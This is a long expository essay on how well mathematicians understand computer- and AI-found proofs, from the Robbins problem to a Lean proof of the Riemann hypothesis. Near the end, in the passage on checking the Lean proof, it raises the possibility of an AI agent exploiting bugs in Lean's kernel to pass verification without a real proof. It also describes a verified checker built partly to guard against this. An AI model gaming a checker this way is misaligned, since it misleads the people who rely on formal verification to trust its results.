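The Robbins problem is about Boolean algebra, the rules that govern "and", "or" and "not". The same rules describe sets, if x + y means everything in x or y and n(x) means everything outside x. In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all the rules. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. Herbert Robbins proposed a shorter replacement for the third:

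n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

For sets, this means that the only things in both "x or y" and "x or not y" are the things in x, which is easy to see. The hard question was whether every Robbins algebra, meaning any system that obeys Robbins's equation and the two rules about sums, must also obey the rest of Boolean algebra. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) notes that every known Robbins algebra was Boolean, which left mathematicians with few examples for building intuition.

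In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. Steve Winker had already shown that a Robbins algebra must be Boolean if it satisfies certain extra conditions, such as containing elements c and d with c + d = c. EQP completed the proof by showing that every Robbins algebra satisfies such a condition.

EQP's proof had 17 steps, later reduced to eight, so its length did not make it hard to understand. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) describes such a proof as a combinatorial object, a sequence of valid statements that a program finds by searching a vast space of sequences. Most proofs that people find also have a "story" about the ideas that led to them, which EQP's proof lacked.

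People soon rewrote EQP's proof. *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019) lists an "anthropomorphized version" that Stanley Burris circulated privately in about 1997, and a revision that Bernd Dahn published in 1998. A mathematician can follow Dahn's version without knowing how EQP works. It is less clear whether his version makes the result seem natural, since a readable derivation can still look like a series of lucky substitutions.

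Mathematicians have also used the theorem. *Linear groupoids and the associated wreath products* shows that Robbins's equation and (x + y) + z = y + (z + x) are enough to define Boolean algebra. A computer found the proof that order doesn't matter. A person can then show in one line that grouping doesn't matter either:

(x + y) + z = (y + x) + z = x + (z + y) = x + (y + z)

The rest follows from the Robbins theorem. Anybody could use the theorem as an established fact without having read EQP's proof, so this use is little evidence that people understand the proof.

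### Why 7,825?

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that they can't in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but becomes impossible when 7,825 is included.

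The question is easy to turn into a problem for a SAT solver. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple gives two constraints: its variables cannot all be true, and they cannot all be false. The program that writes out the constraints has only 19 lines.

People can also understand how the researchers simplified the problem. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple can be ignored, because the number can be placed last, in whichever group keeps the triple split. Repeatedly removing such triples cut the numbers involved from 6,494 to 3,745. The two groups are interchangeable, so the researchers also put 2,520, the number that appears in the most triples, in the first group.

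They then split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixes the groups of between 12 and 49 numbers. Placing some numbers determines where others must go. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, 5 must be in the second, and if 12 is also in the second, 13 must be in the first because 5² + 12² = 13². At each split, the program tests the available numbers and chooses one for which both options simplify the problem a lot. It divides each case again in the same way, producing billions of smaller cases. A second program shows that each of these leads to a contradiction and records constraints that it can reuse in related cases.

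The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. A good rule for splitting the problem was essential. The default rule would have taken an estimated 300,000 hours of processor time. The researchers cut this to 35,000 by adjusting what they call "magic constants" by hand. So they understand the general strategy well, but found its best settings partly by trial and error.

Heule and colleagues compressed the full proof from almost 200 terabytes to 14. That was still too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they split the cases. Anyone with about 13,000 hours of processor time can regenerate the proof from it, and checking the proof takes another 16,000 hours. A program must also check that the million cases cover every possibility. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that other researchers repeated the work and checked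 all the cases with a formally verified program. Anyone who trusts the translation into constraints therefore has excellent reason to believe the theorem.

There is a partial explanation of why valid divisions stop at 7,824. If 2,520 is in the first group, then 2,304 numbers are in the same group in every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824. Two of them, 5,180 and 5,865, are always in the first group, and 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825². Two others, 625 and 7,800, are always in the second, and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825². So 7,825 cannot go in either group.

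But the search is the only known explanation for why those four numbers have to be where they are. A general lack of freedom in placing the numbers up to 7,824 can't be the reason, because the researchers found a solution in which more than 1,500 of the numbers that belong to triples could go in either group. Nor does 7,825 belong to unusually many triples. It is the largest number in seven, whereas 5,525 is the largest in 22. The threshold may simply be where a great many constraints happen to become too tight, with no deeper reason.

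Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, proofs like theirs are "a giant heap of random information". They ask whether a readable proof exists or whether splitting the problem into an enormous number of cases is the best anyone can do.

### Twenty-two million small theorems

In the Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, machines produced an enormous number of proofs, most of them short. The project studied magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that combines any two members into a third. The operation can be ordinary addition, but it need not obey any particular rule. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, took the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use ◇ at most four times, and determined for every pair whether a magma that obeys the first must obey the second. By 14 April 2025 they had settled all 22,028,942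 questions and formalised the answers in Lean.

About 37% of the implications are true. Most of these follow from others by chaining them together or reversing the order of the operation, so only 10,657 needed a direct proof. People proved a very small number by hand. Automated provers, which combine equations until they reach the desired one or a contradiction, proved a set from which all the rest follow. Language models did little beyond helping with code, although ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law.

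The false implications required more ingenuity. A small multiplication table that obeys one law and breaks the other can often disprove an implication, but about two dozen cases each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. When the project reported its results in December 2025, one question about finite magmas was still open, along with its mirror image.

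Some machine proofs in the project were hard to follow, and Tao challenged people to find an alternative to one of them. The prover Vampire had needed 62 steps to show that the first of these laws implies the second:

- Law 650: x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y))
- Law 448: x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z)))

Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, built a tool that breaks a proof into lemmas, uses two provers to prove each one again, and assembles the shortest combination. The tool cut the proof to 20 steps, and cut the proof of another implication from 151 steps to 10.

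Michael Kinyon's answer to the challenge is more informative, although it has 24 steps. He used the prover Prover9 to show that law 650 implies x ◇ y = x, which means the operation ignores its second input. Law 448 is then obvious, because its right-hand side is x combined with something, which is just x. So is every other law whose two sides begin with the same variable. Several lemmas in the shortened proof contain the expression x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ x), which Kinyon's result shows is equal to x, so much of that proof consists of complicated ways of writing x.

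People can now say what law 650 means, but they still need a calculation found by computer, or a similar one done by hand, to see why it has that meaning. Bruno Le Floch wrote a pen-and-paper proof of the original implication, loosely based on several runs of Prover9 to which he supplied intermediate results. Project members also wrote a readable proof that a certain law forces all elements of a magma to be equal. All previously known proofs of this result had come from a computer.

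Nobody has tried to do this for most of the other machine proofs. Bolan and colleagues suspect that by using provers so early, they may have missed some interesting human proofs. But for one law, they developed a sophisticated theory to show what it does not imply, and only later found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary for that purpose. If they had found the counterexamples first, they would not have looked for the theory. A proof can therefore stay opaque simply because the question is settled and nobody has a reason to return to it.

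The answers may also follow a broader pattern. The project trained a small neural network on 1% of them, and it predicted the rest with 99.3% accuracy, whereas always guessing "false" would be right about 63% of the time. Bolan and colleagues think that learning how implications chain together probably doesn't fully explain this accuracy, but they have not identified what else the network learned.

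### Truths with no short proof

Some theorems have no short proof in a given system. For example, when one law of magmas implies another, you can always prove it by substituting equals for equals. But no program can decide, for every pair of laws, whether one implies the other. If there were a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof, based on the length of the laws, a program could decide this by trying every proof up to that limit. So there is no such limit, and some implications between short laws must have extraordinarily long shortest proofs, even though every step is a simple substitution.

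Kurt Gödel showed how to write a statement of this kind. For a system T that can express ordinary arithmetic, one example is "This statement has no proof in T with fewer than a googolplex symbols." A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

Suppose the statement had such a proof. T could then prove, by a direct check, that this proof exists and so that the statement is false. T would have proved both the statement and its negation. So if T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, the statement has no short proof and is therefore true.

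T can still prove the statement the long way, with a proof that covers each of the finitely many strings with fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirms that none is a proof of the statement. Anyone who assumes that T is consistent can use the argument in the previous paragraph instead, but that argument can't be carried out within T, because by another of Gödel's theorems a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

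A less contrived example is the statement that no contradiction has a proof in T with at most m symbols. Writing it down takes about as many symbols as m has digits. The length of its shortest proof in T grows at least as fast as some fixed power of m, according to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026). But in a system that can prove T's consistency, the proof is about as long as the statement (*Incompleteness in the finite domain*, 2016).

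Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski generalised this speed-up. Adding any axiom that arithmetic cannot already prove gives some of its existing theorems much shorter proofs, and no computable function limits how much shorter they can get. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a formal proof of their theorem. Stronger systems don't always shorten proofs this much. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes a modest extension of induction that shortens some proofs super-exponentially, while adding certain further principles shortens proofs little further.

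The same thing happens in the simpler logic of true-or-false constraints. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) notes that some statements have exponentially shorter proofs in ordinary textbook systems than in resolution, the basic rule of many SAT solvers. The format used for the Pythagorean triples proof also allows new definitions, which makes it much more powerful than plain resolution, so resolution alone cannot explain the proof's size.

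In Gödel's example, the long proof uses only familiar concepts, and it could be shortened by assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which most mathematicians already accept. But the four-colour theorem and the result on Pythagorean triples might still have short proofs, since no one has ruled them out.

Heule and colleagues conjecture that Pythagorean triples have a threshold like 7,825 for any number of groups, not just two. They say it is conceivable that this is true but that each case has only proofs like theirs, which grow so quickly with the number of groups that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general statement.

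## Which proofs by language models have mathematicians come to understand?

The programs behind the Robbins and Pythagorean triples proofs search through combinations of symbols, and nobody designed them to produce readable proofs. Language models learn from papers that people wrote, and their proofs usually look like those papers. In 2026 they proved major theorems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. Specialists could explain one of the most important proofs within two weeks, while hundreds of others released on the same day got much less attention.

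### A gap with no zeros

The Riemann zeta function starts as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s is a complex number with real part above 1. A standard method extends the function to every other s except 1. The points where it equals zero control how regularly the primes are spread. A zero with real part β can throw the usual estimate for the number of primes below x off by roughly x^β. Apart from some harmless zeros at negative even numbers, all the zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, arranged symmetrically around 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis puts them all at exactly 1/2.

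Until October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The region known to contain no zeros became narrower higher up the complex plane. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that some strip of fixed width, just to the left of the line with real part 1, contains no zeros. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof, found by an unreleased model, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part between 0 and 1/8 either.

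In *Primes between 8th powers?*, Visser (2026) used this to show that there is a prime between n⁸ and (n + 1)⁸ for every positive whole number n. The best earlier result that held for every n was for 86th powers. Mathematicians had already proved that, for very large x, there is a prime in a much shorter interval near x, of length x^0.525, but that theorem does not specify how large x has to be.

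Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November made the 7/8 bound for the zeta function obsolete. The earlier proof of the 7/8 bound is still the better example of translation, because people can explain it.

### One average, two estimates

OpenAI's model worked mostly with the Eisenstein integers, a triangular grid of complex numbers a + bω, where a and b are whole numbers and ω is a cube root of 1 other than 1. They have their own zeta function, which equals ζ(s) multiplied by a related function, so every zero of ζ is also a zero of the Eisenstein version. Both belong to a large family called L-functions, in which each term of the sum is multiplied by the value of a character. A character assigns roots of 1 to numbers so that the value at a product is the product of the values.

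The proof also depends on cubic Gauss sums. The simplest kind is the sum of the cosines of 2πn³/p for n from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. For p = 7, the cubes leave remainders 0, 1, 1, 6, 1, 6 and 6 when divided by 7, and the cosines add up to about 4.74. The sum for this prime must lie between about −5.29 and 5.29. Ernst Kummer noticed in 1846 that these sums are positive more often than expected, and Samuel Patterson later conjectured exactly how strong the bias is.

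Work on Patterson's conjecture stalled for two decades (Quanta Magazine, 2022). Roger Heath-Brown, who had developed a tool called the cubic large sieve, believed that a sharper version would settle the conjecture. Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł discovered that the sharper version was false, which helped them find another route to the conjecture in 2021, according to the University of Illinois. They also developed formulas for summing cubic Gauss sums under divisibility conditions. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Xu and Sang, 2026) lists these formulas as part of the background to OpenAI's proof. Dunn and Radziwiłł's theorem assumed a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematics developed under that assumption later helped to prove part of the hypothesis.

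*Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives the clearest outline of OpenAI's argument. The model built a weighted average involving cubic Gauss sums, with a size parameter Z, and estimated it in two ways.

The direct estimate uses the symmetry of the cubic theta function, a wave-like function whose coefficients contain the Gauss sums. It shows that the average grows no faster than about Z^(3/16).

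The other estimate uses Poisson summation, a standard way of rewriting a sum over a grid as a sum over frequencies. One of the resulting terms contains 1/L, the reciprocal of the L-function under study. This reciprocal is infinite wherever L is zero, so a zero with real part β makes the term grow roughly like Z^(β − 11/16).

If β were 0.9, the term would grow like Z^0.2125, but the whole average can grow only like Z^0.1875. Such a zero therefore cannot exist unless the remaining terms cancel the excess. The bound comes from β = 7/8, where the two exponents are equal.

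Most of the proof is devoted to ruling out that cancellation. The remaining terms contain reciprocals of other L-functions, which might also have zeros far to the right. The model therefore treated the whole family at once and assumed that its zeros reach as far right as β. If another L-function has a zero nearly that far right, two sums built from its character must both be unusually large. Estimates of the average size of such sums show that this is rare, so the remaining terms are too small to cancel the main one.

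A simpler version of the argument gives a boundary of 11/12. The model lowered this boundary by introducing extra prime factors into the average. If their product has size about Z^ℓ, the boundary becomes 11/12 − ℓ/4, which is 7/8 when ℓ = 1/6.

### What other mathematicians did with the proof

Thirteen days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof. Dunn and Radziwiłł were among those working on it. Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new concepts, but this one connected old ones in ways nobody had noticed. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The result still matters because, according to Radziwiłł, most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

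Signs of understanding appeared quickly. Liu's paper, dated 10 October, restates the argument in about thirty pages, though it relies on OpenAI's paper for complete proofs of the main estimates. Liu noticed that the argument still had a little slack when ℓ = 1/6. Raising ℓ by 1/10,000 lowered the boundary by 1/40,000, and adjusting the other parameters brought it to about 0.874957. Liu then proved that no choice of parameters can do better with the same estimates.

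Xu and Sang got further, to 0.8748867, by bounding the average of a quantity that the original argument bounds by its worst case. The total gain over 7/8 is only about 0.0001, but finding it required knowing which estimate was looser than necessary.

Other work extended the theorem to all number fields. David Cureton and Jesse Thorner got a boundary of 31/32 in a report for the company Axiom Math, which lists them as investigators. In *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Liu (2026) followed their strategy, added Xu and Sang's averaging, and got a boundary of about 0.8748866 for every number field. *An exhaustion-aware product moment and zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions* (2026) continued this line of work in November.

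In *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, Ji (2026) aimed for a shorter, more readable proof. It replaces the Eisenstein integers with the Gaussian integers, a square grid of numbers a + bi, and cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones, which use fourth powers. Its boundary of 599/600 is much weaker, but any fixed number below 1 is enough to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Ji shortened the proof by studying one zeta function instead of a family and by using a published estimate of how many L-functions have zeros far to the right.

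Ji's version also makes it easier to see how Gauss sums are related to the zeros of the zeta function ζ. If no prime divides c twice, the square of its quartic Gauss sum is |c|² times μ(c), apart from a simple factor of absolute value 1. The value of μ(c) is 1 when c has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. Adding up the values of μ, weighted as in the zeta function, gives 1/ζ. An average of Gauss sums can therefore contain 1/ζ, and the zeros of ζ affect the average's growth.

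It is hard to tell how much of this understanding was human. In both papers, Liu discloses using OpenAI's Codex to help with drafting, checking references and searching for better bounds, and Anthropic's Claude to help with auditing. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions, and that the true share is probably higher. A slightly better constant is weak evidence that a person understands a proof, because a model can search for good parameters. Moving the argument to a different number system is better evidence, because someone or something had to work out which parts depended on the old one. Hexagon, a new preprint server that hosts the Cureton and Thorner report, now asks contributors to state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

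### The rest of the October release

Quanta Magazine counts 377 results in OpenAI's release, and Visser counts 722 preprints. The figures are compatible because one result can have several preprints. For example, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis has two, one for 11/12 and one for 7/8. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports more than 350 findings.

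About 42% of the preprints, or roughly 300, come with a Lean formalisation, according to Visser. By 14 October, OpenAI had withdrawn at least three preprints because of computational errors and corrected another twelve. Together these make up about 2% of the total. That share is low, but it depends on how many people had looked for mistakes in those eight days.

Visser also complained that most of the preprints are "unreadable" and that a journal editor would reject them without sending them to referees. This is one reader's early impression of a very large collection, but it fits Tao's account of AI-written proofs. The quasi-Riemann proof shows that a result can still be worth the effort experts spend rewriting it. For most of the 377 results, nobody has yet published a simpler proof or an extension.

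### Two-thirds of the zeros

Two months earlier, Claude had proved a different partial result about the same zeros. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner encouraged it to keep going, and it spent another day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It greatly improved the lower bound on the proportion of zeros that obey the hypothesis.

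Accounts of this result give different numbers, mostly because of rounding. The old record was 5/12 or very slightly more, which is 41.7% (Anthropic truncates it to 41.6%). *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) gives the basic new bound as two-thirds, or 66.7%. A better choice of weighting function raises it to 67.25%, which Anthropic reports as 67.2%. The new bound is for zeros that are also simple (not repeated), for which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) puts the previous record at about 41%.

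The two-thirds figure comes from Hugh Montgomery's 1973 argument, which assumes the Riemann hypothesis. Montgomery counted a repeated zero as many times as it occurs and gave each copy a weight equal to that number, so a double zero counts as two zeros of weight 2. His estimate implies that the average weight is at most 4/3. Simple zeros have weight 1 and repeated zeros have weight at least 2, so at most a third of the zeros can be repeated, and at least two-thirds must be simple.

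Montgomery needed the hypothesis to ensure that every term in a certain sum was positive. Claude removed this assumption by putting information about the zeros into a large matrix. Zeros on the line contribute positive directions to the matrix, and each mirror-image pair off the line contributes a negative direction as well. Claude then used an inequality that holds even when some directions are negative. The necessary estimates came from recent papers by Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston and others, and from work by Farzad Aryan and Enrico Bombieri.

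Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both mathematicians at Anthropic, checked Claude's paper and condensed the proof into a short note for experts. The specialists Goldston and Brian Conrey also examined the paper. Claude formalised the result in Lean with another member of staff. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, James Maynard of Oxford said that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude seemed to have supplied. He saw no way to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis.

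Other mathematicians soon found better explanations. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) called Claude's argument technically intricate and said that its main mechanism was "not immediately transparent". Lamzouri's proof is conceptually simpler and gives the same bound. It also gives two estimates that are not in Claude's paper, one of which is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both.

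In November, *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026) rederived the bound from papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. This raises the question of whether somebody could have combined those papers 26 years before Claude did. Perhaps they could have, but the new derivation came after everyone knew that a proof existed and what it should give. The mathematics had been available for decades, which helps explain why people understood Claude's version so quickly.

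### A faster way to connect a network

The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns, given the cost of each possible cable. An old method is to go through the cables from cheapest to most expensive, laying each one unless it would close a loop. This always works, but sorting a million cables by cost takes about 20 million comparisons. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time is proportional to the number of cables.

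A method that makes random choices has achieved this on average since the 1990s. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method without random choices and proved that, up to a constant factor, it is as fast as any such method that works by comparing costs. But they could not determine how fast it was.

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that runs in linear time and makes no random choices. They wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. If their method uses only comparisons, then Pettie and Ramachandran's method also runs in linear time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the new method in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

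Here the translation came before publication, so readers got a simplified version from people who could answer questions about it. The paper is too recent for the lack of follow-up work to mean much.

### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Euler equations do the same for an idealised fluid without internal friction. A solution blows up if some quantity, such as speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. Whether a smooth three-dimensional solution of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

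In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, provided that a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The report is 166 pages long. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had posted a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had worked with AI for about a year, building on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The first two outside papers on OpenAI's construction took it as given and studied what it depends on.

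The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observed that researchers were now using Lean as a kind of time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean verification wasn't finished.

The proofs announced in November don't need an outside force, so they concern the versions of the problems that most people have in mind. On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how well digested they were:

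1. For the Euler equations, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a proof that people can read, with heavy help from AI, and also had a Lean version.
2. For the Navier–Stokes equations, Alpöge and Buckmaster had a Lean proof and a paper that is "technically human-readable". The general strategy is clear, but they still needed to write the proof up properly.
3. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was only an enormous Lean proof.

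Experts had thought the Navier–Stokes strategy might work. The idea is to find a flow that keeps repeating the same motion on a smaller scale. Under these equations, a copy at half the size moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first round takes one second, infinitely many rounds take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, by which time the speed is infinite.

A computer can find such a flow only approximately. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close by, much as 1.41² < 2 < 1.42² shows that 2 has a square root between 1.41 and 1.42. A reader can follow the proof without learning why a suitable approximate flow exists, because the computer shows that one exists by producing it. People therefore partly understand the result, as they do the constructions they can use without explaining every number in them.

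### What the understood proofs have in common

A proof's length makes a large difference to whether mathematicians can understand it. An expert can work through Liu's thirty-page outline in days, but nobody can read millions of lines of Lean that way. Short proofs can also be hard to understand, such as EQP's 17-step proof of the Robbins problem.

It helps more if the proof uses ideas that somebody already knows well. Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed some of the techniques behind the quasi-Riemann proof. Goldston had co-written one of the papers that Claude built on, and Buckmaster had co-written a proof of blow-up for fluids driven by an outside force before the November proofs. They could judge the machine's work without first learning a new subject.

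They also had good reasons to make the effort. A theorem about the zeta function attracts experts immediately, whereas a technical result in a small field may have only a few possible readers, all of them busy. This difference in fame makes it harder to compare how easily the proofs can be explained. Some of the neglected October preprints may be just as easy to explain, but a specialist would have to try in order to find out.

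Familiar ideas may also have made these theorems easier for the models to find, since the models had learned from the same literature. If so, proofs that draw less on that literature could take people much longer to understand.

Mathematicians can understand a proof without having anyone to ask about it, though having someone helps. OpenAI put no human names on its October papers, and a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that the quasi-Riemann paper was the work of everyone at the company. Outside experts still understood that paper. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest the Riemann proof, but notes that they can at least ask Alpöge about it.

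## How much of the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis is understood?

Alpöge himself can explain only part of the proof. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note and a Lean archive, and wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved. The archive has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper.

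The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the trivial ones, has real part 1/2. It implies that the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than √x. The zeros carry information about primes because, as Euler discovered, the sum that defines the zeta function equals a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) illustrates this equality, which holds because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The archive also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, where the terms have a repeating pattern of signs or other weights.

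Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Their conclusions are now theorems, and anyone can use them without reading the proof.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented for counting solutions modulo a prime p. Suppose N values of x have some property, such as making x³ − x a square modulo p. Stepanov builds a nonzero polynomial with a zero of multiplicity M at each of these values. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so N is at most D/M. When M is near √p, this bound exceeds the expected count by only about √p. The Riemann hypothesis gives the same kind of accuracy for counting primes.

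You can detect a polynomial's repeated roots by taking its derivative. For example, (x − 3)² has a repeated root at 3, and its derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero there. This method doesn't work for ordinary primes because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge says he recognised Stepanov's argument, without the multiplicity, in one of the results OpenAI released in October. He was also working on a simplified setting, where he had found a very simple argument for an analogue of the hypothesis that André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved decades earlier. He saw how two quite different ideas might combine there, and guided Claude towards a similar situation among the whole numbers.

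In the note, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that from that point "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A chain of theta lifts replaced multiplicity. A theta lift uses a theta function (a wave-like function similar to the one in the quasi-Riemann proof) to turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each added lift has the same effect as raising the multiplicity by one. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but added "what else could it be?", perhaps because Stepanov's multiplicity is also roughly a square root.

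A long chain needs symmetric functions on higher-rank groups, and Alpöge says he has little mastery of these. His note's timeline of the discovery runs from 6 October to 16 November. For the steps where Claude was the expert, he paraphrased a summary by Claude and warned readers that it might make no sense.

Alpöge and Claude also produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem is that a number other than 1/2 is either more than 1/2 or less than 1/2. Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post this version and released only the Lean archive. Under Tao's rule that authors should not publish a proof they can't explain in a clear talk, he would have kept the archive private too for now. Alpöge says he plans to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly, and he expects it to become much shorter.

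### A day of checking

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it to check that it matches what mathematicians mean. It is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean needs every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it a placeholder there. The statement excludes 1 for this reason. A person has to read details like this one, but they take up only a few lines.

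Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.

To check that the theorem in the archive is the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar-looking statement, members of the community put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that the two matched. Someone can also slip an extra assumption into a Lean proof or leave a placeholder where a step should be. Lean can list everything that a theorem assumes, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms.

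The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Sutherland ran the proof through several checkers written by different people. One took 28 minutes and another took just over three. An older version of the faster checker had returned no verdict because it didn't support one of the definitions in the archive.

This last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but wrote the faster checker, con-leche, partly because of this concern. Con-leche has a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that it cannot accept a proof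 of a false statement.

*Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the blog Number 10, mentions critics who found some of the archive's intermediate definitions empty. An empty definition can make a lemma useless, but it cannot make the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel has checked every step of the proof.

The theorem is about as certain as anything in mathematics. But McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something nobody understands is not a proof.

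### The route of the proof

Readers soon worked out the proof's overall structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, gives the clearest account and divides the argument into three steps.

The proof concerns a sum over prime powers. Each prime power n up to y adds log p × (y/n − 1), where p is the prime dividing n. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is about 9.11. The expected total, y log y minus about 1.577y, is 7.25, so the excess is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the excess always stays within about 0.046√y of 1.84. At y = 10 the limit is 0.15, and the actual deviation is 0.02.

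A zero with a real part of 0.6 would eventually make the excess swing up and down by roughly y^0.6, which is much more than √y when y is large. Because the swings go both ways, the proof only needs to show that the excess never rises too high, which is easier than bounding it from both sides.

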